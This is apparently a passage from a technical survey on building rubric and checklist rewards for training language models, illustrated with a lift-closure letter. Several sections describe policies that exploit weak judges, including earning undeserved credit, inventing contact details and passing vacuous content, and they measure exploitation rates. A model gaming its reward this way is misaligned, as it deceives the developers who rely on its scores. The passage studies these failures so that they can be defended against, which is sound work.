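The training results are clearer. On the stricter FollowBench measure, the policy scored 75.3 with response-based checklists and 72.8 with prompt-only ones. On IFEval the scores were 78.6 and 76.9, the second slightly below the model's 77.3 before training. On InFoBench they were nearly equal, at 84.1 and 84.3. The researchers suggest that the starting model had already learned to follow instructions, so it gained less from checklists that mostly restated them.

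Shen and colleagues tested rubrics by measuring how often a judge using them picked the correct response from a pair. They used JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and PPE, a set of about 10,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B each wrote rubrics and then judged responses with them. In the response-based version, the model was given eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, before writing the rubric.

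| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| From the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| After seeing responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |

Rubrics based on the prompt alone made both judges worse on both benchmarks. On JudgeBench, both judges scored below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Ties might explain part of this, because when both responses meet every criterion, their totals are equal and the judge has no basis for preferring the correct one.

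Writing the rubric after seeing responses removed most of the damage, but the judge did better than with no rubric in only one of the four settings, GPT-4o on JudgeBench, where it gained 11 points. In the other three, it did between 1.0 and 2.4 points worse. These results support looking at responses before writing a rubric, but they give much less support to the idea that such a rubric will improve a judge without further revision. Shen and colleagues got better results in all four settings after splitting broad criteria and removing bad ones.

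### Why seeing responses helps

People who grade work often discover some of their criteria while grading. A housing manager who has to say in advance what makes a good letter will probably mention clarity and courtesy. Then she reads in one letter that the lift will close "from Monday", realizes that a tenant who finds it on Wednesday won't know which Monday that is, and adds a criterion about dates. She already cared about this, but a list she fixed before reading any letters would have left it out.

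Something similar may happen when a language model writes the criteria, but the model could also learn facts from the responses. JudgeBench questions are about subjects like mathematics, where responses can be right or wrong. If GPT-4o reads eight attempts at a problem, it may work out the answer from them and write a rubric that requires it, in which case the attempts would serve as a reference answer.

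Another of Shen and colleagues' tests fits this explanation. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics using their improved method, the judge's accuracy was 73.3% with samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini, 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone, and 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. Shen and colleagues suggest that samples with different styles of reasoning help the rubric writer. Another possible explanation is that Gemini answered more of the questions correctly. But Llama was given samples from the same two models, and its JudgeBench accuracy still didn't rise above the no-rubric level, so having correct answers among the samples can't be enough on its own.

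The lift letter has no answer to copy, so sample letters will probably help mainly by showing what can go wrong. RLCF deliberately includes weak responses, which contain plenty of failures. Shen and colleagues found that replacing Gemini with a small Llama model lowered accuracy to 60.3%, probably because strong responses show where a criterion is too easy to meet. Weak samples seem useful for finding basic requirements and strong ones for telling good responses apart, but neither study compared rubrics written only from weak samples with rubrics written from strong ones.

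### The differences between better and worse responses

If someone has already ranked the responses, the model can also look for what separates the better ones from the worse. OpenRubrics, for example, derives rubrics from preference data. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes the full instructions for one such procedure, which used 2,560 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, each with four answers and their overall scores. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the answers in order of score and wrote three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 3.

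Most of the instructions are meant to keep the model from copying accidental features of the ranking. They tell it to treat the ranking as "guidance, not ground truth", to check that the prompt justifies each criterion, to write criteria that also apply to other valid answers, and not to reward length by itself. Rankings can carry the biases of whoever made them. If annotators tended to prefer long responses, as in PRISM, a model looking for differences might well write "gives a detailed explanation" as a criterion. Stating the bias as a criterion would make it easier to see, but the policy would still learn it.

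The benchmarks in *MatrixReward* mainly test ways of turning verdicts into a reward, so their results provide little evidence about whether this is a good source of criteria. Shen, Qiu and colleagues made a more direct comparison using an earlier method, Chasing the Tail, which repeatedly revises a rubric to separate pairs of high-quality responses. In all four of their settings, it beat rubrics that a model wrote after simply reading responses, but only by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Showing the model some responses accounted for most of the improvement over rubrics written from the prompt alone.

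### Finding criteria for the lift letter

Suppose the developers start with only the manager's request for a letter telling tenants that the lift will be closed for two weeks. A model might propose that the letter should:

- say that the lift will be closed
- say that the closure will last two weeks
- address the tenants
- be clear
- be courteous

Only the last of these is among the rubric's five checks, as check D. The first three restate the request. A careful writer might also think of the dates or the stairs, but neither is in the request.

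The developers then collect two flawed letters. The first is 90 words long and says that the lift will close for two weeks "from Monday". It invites tenants to contact the office with questions but gives no telephone number or address. The second gives the exact dates and says that a porter will help anyone who cannot use the stairs. It also lacks contact details, and it runs to 340 words because it begins with two paragraphs about the lift's maintenance history.

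The vague "from Monday" suggests check A, the dates. The invitation to contact the office makes the missing contact details obvious, which suggests C. The long history suggests E, the word limit. A reader could easily overlook that the short letter doesn't mention the stairs, but the porter in the longer letter makes the omission noticeable and suggests B. So two bad letters are enough to find the four checks that the prompt-only list missed.

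Here, looking for failures would lead to different checks than looking for differences. Neither letter has contact details, so a model that only compared them would have no reason to propose C. A model that only looked for mistakes in the short letter could miss B, because the letter says nothing wrong about the stairs.

Some candidates would also be too narrow. "Does not describe the lift's maintenance history" would penalize the longer letter but not one padded with apologies, and it would also penalize a useful sentence explaining why the repair is necessary. Other important criteria might be missing. Neither letter explains how a wheelchair user on the fifth floor would escape a fire while the lift is closed. A model could read many similar letters without finding that omission, but a fire safety officer would probably ask about it straight away.

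## Deciding which candidates to keep

The developers of the lift letter now have more candidates than they can use. Besides checks A to E, their list might include "says that the lift will be closed", "gives a telephone number or email address", "apologizes at least twice" and, from the fire safety officer, "explains how a wheelchair user would get out in a fire". The drawback of keeping them all is that each extra check in a weighted average reduces the others' share of the reward.

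### Five tests

A developer can ask four questions about each candidate and one about the whole list:

- Does it matter to the task? Tenants gain nothing from a letter that names the lift's manufacturer.
- Does it point in the right direction? "Apologizes at least twice" probably favours the more padded of two letters.
- Does it separate responses? Nearly every letter says that the lift will be closed, so this check rarely affects which letter scores higher.
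- Is it new? "Gives a telephone number or email address" is almost the same as check C. Keeping both with a weight of 2 would raise the share of the reward that depends on contact details from a fifth to a third, although nobody decided that they had become more important.
- Does the list as a whole cover what matters? Without B, it doesn't, however good the other checks are.

Decision analysts worked on a similar problem long before language models. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa discussed how to choose attributes for comparing options, such as plans for an airport. They wanted the set of attributes to be complete, operational (usable by the decision makers), decomposable (so that its parts can be assessed separately), nonredundant and as small as possible. Completeness and nonredundancy correspond to the last two questions above. They suggested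 including an attribute only if leaving it out could change the choice. This test covers separation as well as importance, because even an attribute that matters, such as the price of a house, can't affect the choice if it is the same for every option.

This reasoning works when the options are fixed, but training changes the responses. If every letter the policy writes now gives the dates, check A has no effect on which letter scores highest, and a decision analyst could drop it. But without that check, a policy learning to stay under 200 words could start leaving out the dates without losing any reward. So it can be worth keeping a check that every response currently passes, even though the policy learns nothing from it for now.

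Separation is also a poor test by itself. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model propose revised criteria for 750 prompts, then favoured those whose scores differed across six sample responses and on which two judges agreed. Of the criteria chosen this way, 17.84% were invalid for the task. Checking each criterion's meaning first removed all the invalid ones, which is unsurprising because the same check defined validity. It also kept only about half of the gain in separation. Judges using the checked criteria picked the preferred response 49.9% of the time, compared with 49.0% without the check. Both figures are close to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that invalid criteria get through than that removing them improves judging.

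### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Shen and colleagues built several of these tests into a procedure called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). It extends the response-based rubrics described in the previous section:

1. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses and proposes an initial rubric.
2. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model proposes exactly two narrower criteria that might tell those samples apart.
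3. A direction filter discards criteria that favour responses from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over responses from a stronger one, GPT-4o.
4. A redundancy filter, which is another language model prompt, discards a new criterion if an existing one already covers at least 70% of its meaning. A similar prompt looks for criteria that contradict each other.
5. The procedure repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has rejected 15 proposals, on the assumption that few useful criteria are left to find.

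For example, if six of eight sample letters are courteous, the model might split check D into "acknowledges the inconvenience" and "makes requests politely rather than giving orders".

On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 by the third round. When GPT-4o both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses, it picked the correct response 73.3% of the time with the final rubrics, up from 66.8% with the one-pass rubrics in the previous section. RRD with equal weights scored 70.0%, so about half of the gain comes from weights that reduce the influence of correlated criteria.

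The 73.3% may slightly overstate the procedure's accuracy, because Shen and colleagues tried stopping after 5, 10, 15 or 20 rejections, and 15 gave the best result on the same 350 pairs. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 70.0% at 15 rejections to 66.3% at 20, a difference of only 13 pairs. But the procedure also helped on PPE, the set of human preferences, where GPT-4o scored 73.7% with RRD and 67.1% without a rubric.

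In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran RRD with different models and equal weights. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini applied them. The table shows how often the rubrics favoured the better response, compared with rubrics that the same model wrote from the prompt alone.

| Test set | Prompt alone | RRD |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 62.0% | 72.6% |
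| JudgeBench, reasoning | 53.7% | 67.8% |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 70.6% | 77.8% |
| JudgeBench, coding | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 77.6% | 83.7% |
| RM-Bench, code | 69.0% | 66.1% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 64.4% | 60.0% |
| RM-Bench, safety | 89.9% | 80.9% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 74.7% | 69.7% |

RRD mostly helped on questions with a right answer and hurt on chat and safety, which are closer to the open-ended tasks that need rubrics most. The loss on safety might come from splitting. If the best response to a dangerous request is a short refusal, it will fail most criteria that require specific content. The rerun did not test this explanation, and RRD might have done better with its usual weights.

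### Why a near-duplicate adds almost nothing

Shen and colleagues justify the procedure with an upper bound on how often a rubric picks the worse response from a pair. The bound depends on how often each check favours the better response and on whether the checks make the same mistakes.

Suppose a check always favours one response over the other, and favours the better one 70% of the time. Its edge, written μ, is the difference between how often it is right and how often it is wrong, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If a verdict for one response counts as +1 and a verdict for the other as −1, the variance of the verdicts around their average is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. For a whole rubric, let w be the list of weights, μ the list of edges and Σ the table of variances and covariances of the checks' errors. The bound then depends on the ratio

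(w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The ratio's numerator is the square of the weighted sum of the edges, and its denominator is the variance of the weighted total. This variance is larger when the checks tend to be wrong about the same pairs. The probability of picking the worse response is at most e raised to minus half this ratio, so a higher ratio is better.

For the single check, the ratio is 0.4²/0.84, or 0.190. Adding a second check that is just as accurate but makes independent mistakes doubles the sum of the edges to 0.8 and the variance to 1.68, which raises the ratio to 0.8²/1.68, or 0.381. If the errors of the two checks instead have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the total is 3.192, and the second check raises the ratio only to 0.200.

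| Equally weighted checks | Ratio | Upper bound on errors |
|---|---|---|
| One that is right 70% of the time | 0.190 | 91% |
| Two of these with independent errors | 0.381 | 83% |
| Two of these with errors correlated at 0.9 | 0.200 | 90% |
| Two independent ones, plus one that is right 40% of the time | 0.136 | 93% |
| Two independent ones, plus one that is right 55% of the time | 0.303 | 86% |

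Adding near-duplicates doesn't help much either. Twenty checks with errors correlated at 0.9 have a ratio of 0.21, while twenty independent checks have a ratio of 3.81 and an error bound of about 15%. Going from 7 criteria to 20 is therefore useful only if the new criteria add different information.

The fourth row of the table shows that adding a check that is wrong more often than right makes the rubric worse than a single good check. In the last row, the added check is right more often than wrong but still lowers the ratio. Shen and colleagues argue that adding checks with a positive edge keeps reducing the bound, but their derivation assumes that the checks are uncorrelated and have equal edges and weights. A weak check can add more noise than information if it has the same weight as the strong ones. Giving it a smaller weight would solve this, but developers usually don't know the edges,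 since measuring them requires pairs of responses in which someone has already identified the better one.

The bound is also very loose. For a single check that is right 70% of the time, it allows an error rate of up to 91%, while the actual rate is 30%. The ratio is more useful for comparing rubrics than for predicting a rubric's accuracy.

### What the filters get wrong

The direction filter relies on the stronger model writing the better response. Suppose GPT-4o's lift letter is 260 words long and Llama's is 150. The filter would then discard check E, the word limit, because it favours the weaker model. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can fail where people prefer brevity, caution or an admission of uncertainty. For such tasks, they recommend turning the filter off, comparing several strong models or exempting the affected criteria. Developers would need to know in advance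 which criteria to exempt, but the filter was meant to find bad criteria automatically.

In one of their own examples, the final rubric works against the user's request. The user wants an email selling website speed optimization to online shops, and wants it as short as possible. The initial rubric has seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a rule against technical detail. The final rubric has 30 criteria but no word limit, and only a vague criterion about concise language reflects the request for brevity. Other criteria ask for case studies, statistics, a metaphor, an outline of the process and the specific technologies used. A three-sentence email would fail most of these, so a policy trained on this rubric would learn to write a long one.

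The paper does not explain which step removed the limit, but the direction filter can't have caused every problem. Splitting tends to produce criteria about content, because a model generating narrower criteria can nearly always add another thing the response should mention. For the prompt "Write me an essay about monkeys", RRD turned seven criteria into 33 and lost the one requiring an introduction, body and conclusion.

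The redundancy filter also missed obvious duplicates. The email rubric has two criteria about search engine rankings, and the monkey rubric has two about monkeys in visual art, music and dance. Most responses will probably meet both criteria in a pair or neither, so the second criterion adds little information while doubling the reward for one point.

Finding duplicates by correlation instead of meaning can flag checks that require different things. If careful writers give both the dates and a contact, checks A and C will agree on most sample letters, but a policy could easily learn to satisfy one without the other. Before deleting either, a developer should ask whether a letter could reasonably meet one and fail the other.

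Filters can only remove criteria, so coverage depends on what the model proposes. Qian and colleagues compared model-written criteria with expert-written ones on 1,500 prompts from HealthBench and another benchmark. A simple list covered 52% of the experts' criteria according to one judge model and 42% according to another. Building the list by splitting broad criteria into narrower ones raised coverage to 57% and 44%. Splitting seems to help a little, but around half of the experts' criteria are still missing. The judges differ by more than the gain from splitting, so measured coverage depends considerably on which judge is used.

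### From fixed pairs to training

The error bound applies to pairs of existing responses. Training shifts the policy toward new responses that score well, which can change a check's edge. Check C may have a positive edge at first and lose it once the policy learns to invent telephone numbers. The bound does not limit how much the edge can change during training.

Shen and colleagues tested their rubrics in training, using about 4,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On BiGGen Bench, which tests general abilities, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 77.9% to 82.8% with RRD and to 79.2% with one-pass rubrics. On the hard part of HealthBench, it rose from 55.9% to 61.7% with RRD and to 59.3% with one-pass rubrics. This is reasonable evidence that RRD can improve a policy, although both benchmarks use rubrics for grading, which favours this kind of training. The paper also reports that RRD increased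 the training reward by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubric methods. That comparison means little because each policy's reward came from a different set of rubrics.

Yang and colleagues argue that refining a rubric on available responses misses responses that exploit it. In their method, RubricArmor, one model writes poor responses that pass every criterion, and another repairs the rubric to catch them. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite writing the rubrics, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 62.1% to 73.6%, while the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66. Refining a rubric may therefore provide much of its benefit without making the rubric longer, which fits Keeney and Raiffa's preference for small sets.

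### Measuring agreement on what is essential

All these procedures leave open who decides whether a criterion matters. In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed asking a panel of experts whether each item in a test is essential. If n of N experts say yes, the content validity ratio is

(n − N/2) / (N/2)

The content validity ratio is 1 if every expert calls an item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if none do. If 8 of 10 housing experts call check B essential, its ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6.

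Small panels give unstable ratios. With five experts, one changed vote moves the ratio by 0.4. If each expert voted by coin toss, at least four of the five would still call an item essential about 19% of the time.

In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to 60 rubrics written by human experts for professional and command-line tasks. All the votes came from GPT-5.5, which invented five expert personas for each task, such as a medical director and a cardiologist for a task about ambulance care, and voted on each criterion as each persona.

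The paper also sorts rubric failures into nine categories. Three experts criticized 85 rubrics written by people and models. A language model then grouped their comments into proposed categories, which the experts revised. The examples below apply the categories to the lift letter.

| Failure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Uses a vague term without explaining it | "The letter is professional" |
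| Ungrounded verification | Asks for a factual check without the means to do it | "The dates are correct", with no dates in the rubric |
| Non-atomic | Combines several requirements in one criterion | "States the dates and gives a contact" |
| Missing criteria | Leaves out a requirement of the prompt | No check covers how long the lift will be closed |
| Rigid | Demands more than the prompt does | "Opens with 'Dear Residents'" |
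| Redundant criteria | Scores the same thing more than once | "Gives a contact" and "says whom to call" |
| Hackable | Gives high scores for something easy to inflate | "Mentions accessibility three times" |
| Misaligned | Scores the wrong objective | "Explains how the lift works" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Lets minor points outweigh essential ones | Courtesy has a weight of 5 and help with the stairs a weight of 1 |

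To see which failures the ratio can detect, Aich and colleagues damaged half of the criteria in each rubric. Making them hackable, rigid or misaligned lowered the average ratio by roughly 0.55 to 0.7, but duplicating, merging or deleting criteria had no significant effect. This follows from averaging. If every criterion has a ratio of 0.6, deleting half of them still leaves an average of 0.6. A developer can therefore use the ratio to find criteria that don't belong, but needs other ways to find duplicates and omissions. Merging two criteria even improved average relevance, another of the paper's measures, because a combined criterion touches on more of the task.

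A simple classifier using 17 measures identified which of eight kinds of damage had been done to a rubric with 75.0% accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 56.7% when asked to name the problem directly. The comparison favours the classifier, which used the differences between each damaged rubric and its original, while Claude saw only one rubric and could also answer that nothing was wrong. But Claude recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, so a developer who asks a model to review a good rubric may get a list of problems that aren't there.

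Aich and colleagues also report that in 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, higher weights tended to go to criteria that the panel considered less essential. The panel was GPT-5.5 in five roles, so this result shows that human experts and a language model disagreed, and it isn't clear which was right. Five votes also give a ratio only six possible values, so some of these reversals could be due to chance.

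### Majorities and minorities

Real experts can disagree because they know different things or because they care about different people. The content validity ratio doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement, or measure how much an item matters to the experts who call it essential.

Suppose ten tenants vote on check B, and only the two who cannot use the stairs call it essential. Its ratio is (2 − 5)/5 = −0.6, so a rule that keeps criteria with a positive ratio would drop it, even though the ratio among those two tenants is 1. Without B, the policy gets no reward for meeting their needs, and it may leave out help with the stairs to keep the letter short. A majority vote on the criteria can therefore remove the minority's standard from every letter, including those for buildings where most tenants are elderly.

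Lowering the overall vote threshold would let in many criteria that matter little to anyone. The developers could instead count votes separately for each affected group and keep a criterion that one group considers essential, perhaps with a condition attached. They would still have to use their own judgment to decide which groups to consult.

If the fire safety officer is the only one of ten experts who calls her criterion essential, its ratio is −0.8, but the other nine may not have thought about a fire. It makes sense to have her explain the risk and then repeat the vote. If the others still disagree, they may think that evacuation instructions belong in a separate notice, which would be a good reason to leave the criterion out of this rubric.

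## Turning a dimension into checks a judge can apply

Suppose the housing manager says that above all she wants the lift letter to be considerate. Few people would object to this as a dimension, but a judge would have to work out what the word means for each letter and might not do so consistently. The developers could make the wording more definite in stages:

1. The letter is considerate.
2. The letter takes account of tenants who will find the closure difficult.
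3. The letter offers help to tenants who cannot use the stairs.
4. The letter names a specific form of help for tenants who cannot use the stairs.

Judges are more likely to agree as the wording gets narrower, but each version leaves something out. Version 2 leaves out tone, so a letter could meet it while scolding tenants for complaining about the last closure. Version 3 leaves out people who can manage the stairs, but not with a pram. Version 4 also gets some letters wrong. An offer of a porter for one hour a day passes, while "call us and we will arrange whatever help you need" fails, although many tenants would find the second offer more considerate.

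Check B is close to version 4, and check D (courtesy) restores some of the tone. How far to narrow the wording depends partly on the judge. A strong judge could probably apply version 3 sensibly, while a weaker one might give credit for any sympathetic sentence.

### What makes a check easy to judge

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* describes RLCF, a method whose checklist items are meant to be yes-or-no questions that a judge can answer about a particular response. The items should also be objective and test one thing each, the paper argues, because wrongly giving credit often does more harm in reinforcement learning than wrongly withholding it. This seems plausible, since a policy can learn to repeat whatever earned it undeserved credit, whereas withheld credit may only slow its learning.

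Developers should split compound checks like "States the dates and gives a contact" into separate checks. A judge can't verify "Tenants will feel reassured" because it can read the letter but can't ask the tenants. A judge can catch an invented telephone number only if the developers write the real one into the check.

Chen and colleagues describe research in which safety judges changed their verdicts when the rubric was reworded slightly, even though the behaviour being judged was the same. A developer can test for this by wording a check in two or three ways and seeing whether the judge's verdicts change.

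### Yes-or-no and graded verdicts

Some checks have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a letter gives a telephone number, but others, such as whether it is courteous, are a matter of degree. RLCF phrases its items as yes-or-no questions but has the judge score each one from 0 to 100. Because the scores vary between attempts, the judge scores each item 25 times and RLCF uses the average. If single scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average would have a standard deviation of 15/√25 = 3 points.

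Averaging reduces random variation but not bias. A judge that mistakes formality for courtesy will probably do so all 25 times. Repeated scoring is also the slowest part of RLCF, although the researchers report that using far fewer scores would reduce accuracy only slightly.

A scale with fewer levels is easier to define. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the judge gives no credit, half credit or full credit. For check D, the developers could reserve half credit for a letter that is polite but gives orders without explaining them. Defining the difference between courtesy scores of 60 and 70 would be much harder. Chen and colleagues also cite work in which raters agreed more after researchers replaced graded scales with yes-or-no criteria, though a yes or no gives the policy less information about how close it came to meeting the criterion.

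### Using a program for part of the work

Language models are unreliable at tasks like counting words, so RLCF asks a model to write a small checking program for a checklist item if the model is highly confident that a program can test the requirement exactly. The program scores a pass as 100 and a fail as 0, and RLCF averages that score with the judge's.

Suppose a letter is 210 words long and the judge, misjudging its length, scores it 80 on check E, the 200-word limit. The program scores it 0, so the combined score is 40, and the letter gets two-fifths of the credit for a limit it exceeded. When a program can check a requirement exactly, it makes more sense to use only the program's score.

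Yu and colleagues do this when training models to answer questions about images. Their rubrics divide criteria into verifiable ones, which a program can decide, and fuzzy ones, which need a judge. For a verifiable criterion, a language model finds the relevant value in the response and a program compares it with the correct value. For check A, the model would copy the closing date from the letter, and the program would compare it with 3 March.

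The model that extracts the value is not given the correct one. If it were, it might read "from Monday" and return "3 March" because it had been given that answer. Yu and colleagues hide the image from the judge for a similar reason. With the image, the judge might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gives it.

They also require the program to check a value from the response, not a model's opinion of it. Otherwise, a developer could ask a model whether the letter is courteous and have a program confirm that the answer was "yes". The check would look exact, but the verdict would still depend entirely on the model's judgment.

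Their method beat training on exact checks alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks, with each of three training sets. It also changes how the scores combine, so not all of the gain comes from the split between verifiable and fuzzy criteria. In separate audits, using programs and hiding information reduced the credit that responses wrongly received.

For the lift letter, programs could check the dates, contact and length. A judge would still need to check for courtesy and help with the stairs, the parts that make the letter considerate.

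### Presence and absence

A presence criterion requires the response to include something, and an absence criterion requires it to avoid something. A judge can confirm that a letter offers help with the stairs by finding one suitable sentence, but has to check the whole letter to confirm that it doesn't blame tenants for wear on the lift. "Contains no false statements" is harder still to check, because the judge also needs to know the facts. Naming a specific fault makes an absence criterion easier to apply, but the check then misses other faults. Rubrics tend to consist mostly of presence criteria, which affects what a policy learns to neglect.

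Faults with negative weights can also confuse a judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instructs the judge to decide whether the fault is present, not whether the response is good. For the fault "runs to 200 words or more", the correct verdict on a letter under 200 words is "false". A judge that answered "true", meaning that the length was fine, would penalize the letter for being short.

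### Training with a weak or a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when a policy trains on a judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and an otherwise identical run used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to responses from different stages of training, but its verdicts never affected the reward.

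On responses from the model before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it was usually too generous when it was wrong. In science, it gave credit that the panel withheld in 19.8% of its verdicts and was too strict in only 4.4%.

The researchers then measured how much of the policy's apparent progress came from such mistakes. Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous measurement. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

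exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three reject) / (weight of all new credits)

For example, suppose the training judge credits a letter with meeting criteria A and B, and 25 steps later credits the policy's new letter with C and D as well. The new letter tells tenants to "contact the office" but gives no number, so all three panel members reject C (weight 2). They accept D (weight 1). The exploitation rate is 2/3, or 67%. If one panel member had accepted C, the rate would be 0. The actual rates combine the criteria for 300 test prompts in each subject.

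| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | stayed within 15–21% | stayed within 19–28% |

These figures cover only new credits, so they don't mean that the weak judge was wrong about most of the credit it gave. If a policy's responses clearly meet a criterion at every measurement, that criterion counts as new only once. A doubtful criterion can repeatedly lose credit and count as new again, so mistakes are probably more common among new credits than among all credits. The error rate among new credits could also rise partly because the policy runs out of real improvements to make.

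Scores on HealthBench, the medical benchmark, suggest that the mistakes did some harm. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. Training with the weak judge still left the policy better than at the start, but the later steps were wasted or slightly harmful. Mahmoud and colleagues did only one run per setting, so some of the 1.6-point decline could be chance. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern in medicine, where exploitation started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

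Some of the strong judge's remaining "exploitation", the 15% to 28%, may be disagreement between equally good judges rather than mistakes. On a separate set of verdicts from human experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. They all scored around 80, and GPT-4o-mini about 75, on a measure that weights passes and fails equally and where 100 is perfect agreement.

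### Common mistakes and how to repair the checks

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each mistake, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. The table applies the three main types to the lift letter.

| Mistake | Share of cases | Failing check | Text that wrongly passes | Repaired check |
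|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits a compound requirement when the response meets only part of it | 36.0% | "Gives a telephone number and the office hours" | A number with no hours | Two checks: "Gives a telephone number" and "Gives the office hours" |
| Credits content that the response never states | 34.6% | "Makes clear that tenants who cannot use the stairs will have help" | "We will do all we can to limit disruption" | "Names a form of help for tenants who cannot use the stairs" |
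| Accepts a match at the wrong level of precision | 29.4% | "Says when the lift will close" | "The lift will close from Monday" | "Gives the calendar date on which the lift will close" |

In the most common subtype, which made up 32.9% of all cases, the judge gave credit when a response met only one of two joint requirements, even though the grading instructions required the response to meet both. A separate check for each requirement is probably safer, because the judge then has to give a verdict on each one.

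The same instructions made an exception for lists that begin with "such as", "for example" or "including", where one item is enough. Under that rule, a letter that gives a telephone number but no office hours would pass the criterion "gives contact details, including a telephone number and the office hours". Anyone who wants a criterion to require both needs to know about the exception.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. Checking for these types is therefore useful even with a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test rewritten criteria, so their results don't show how much repairs like those in the table would help.

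### Credit for missing content

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes "vacuous credit", where a judge gives a high score even though the required information or action is entirely missing. In one example, a patient with a stent wants to know how often to have follow-up visits and whether this depends on the region. One criterion is that the response asks where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge credits it with asking.

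To measure how much verdicts depend on the required content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had received credit during training. GPT-5.5 edited each one to remove the content required by a particular criterion and keep the generic statements. As a control, it also made a version that removed the generic statements and kept the required content. The table shows how many of the original credits the judges still gave.

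| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Removing the required content made some difference, especially to the newer judge, but both judges still credited most of the responses. Some of these responses may have lacked the content before the edit, and GPT-5.5 may not have removed all of it from others. Even so, the results suggest that a response can often earn credit by giving a general impression that it addresses the subject.

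Wrong credit can also change which responses training encourages. Suppose four letters deserve rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, for an average of 0.65. The judge wrongly credits the 0.6 letter with check C, which raises its reward to 0.8 and the group average to 0.7. That letter is now above average, so GRPO makes it more likely instead of less likely. The letter that deserves 0.7 is now only average, so GRPO no longer encourages it.

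Fan and Yoon's repair starts with the wording. A criterion that says the response "considers the patient's location" invites credit for a remark about regions, while "asks for the patient's location" requires an action that the judge can look for. They also have the judge score each criterion from 0 to 1 in three ways:

- satisfaction: whether the response meets the requirement
- coverage: whether it contains the required information or action
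- support: whether the response and the permitted evidence justify giving credit

The criterion's score is the lowest of its three scores. Suppose a letter's only mention of the stairs is "We understand that this will be difficult for some residents". A generous judge might give it 0.9 for satisfaction on check B, but if the judge gives it 0.1 for coverage, the criterion's score is 0.1. The same judge gives all three scores, so taking the lowest works only if asking directly about coverage makes the judge more careful.

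The full method beat ordinary rubric training by 6.0 to 20.4 points on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, and by 2.5 to 3.2 points on the hard part of HealthBench. These gains don't show how much the lowest-score rule contributes, because the method also adjusts weights, revises criteria during training and rewards responses that let another model answer factual questions.

### What separate checks can miss

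A letter can pass every check and still make no sense as a whole. For example, it might say the closure runs from 3 to 17 March and promise help from a porter who starts on 20 March. The letter would pass checks A and B because neither compares the two sentences. The developers could add a check that the porter is available throughout the closure, but they would have to anticipate this contradiction.

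Chen and colleagues argue that judging a response in small pieces makes it harder to notice what is missing overall. They cite an experiment by Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, but its result depends on what the judge splits up, so it supports a narrower conclusion.

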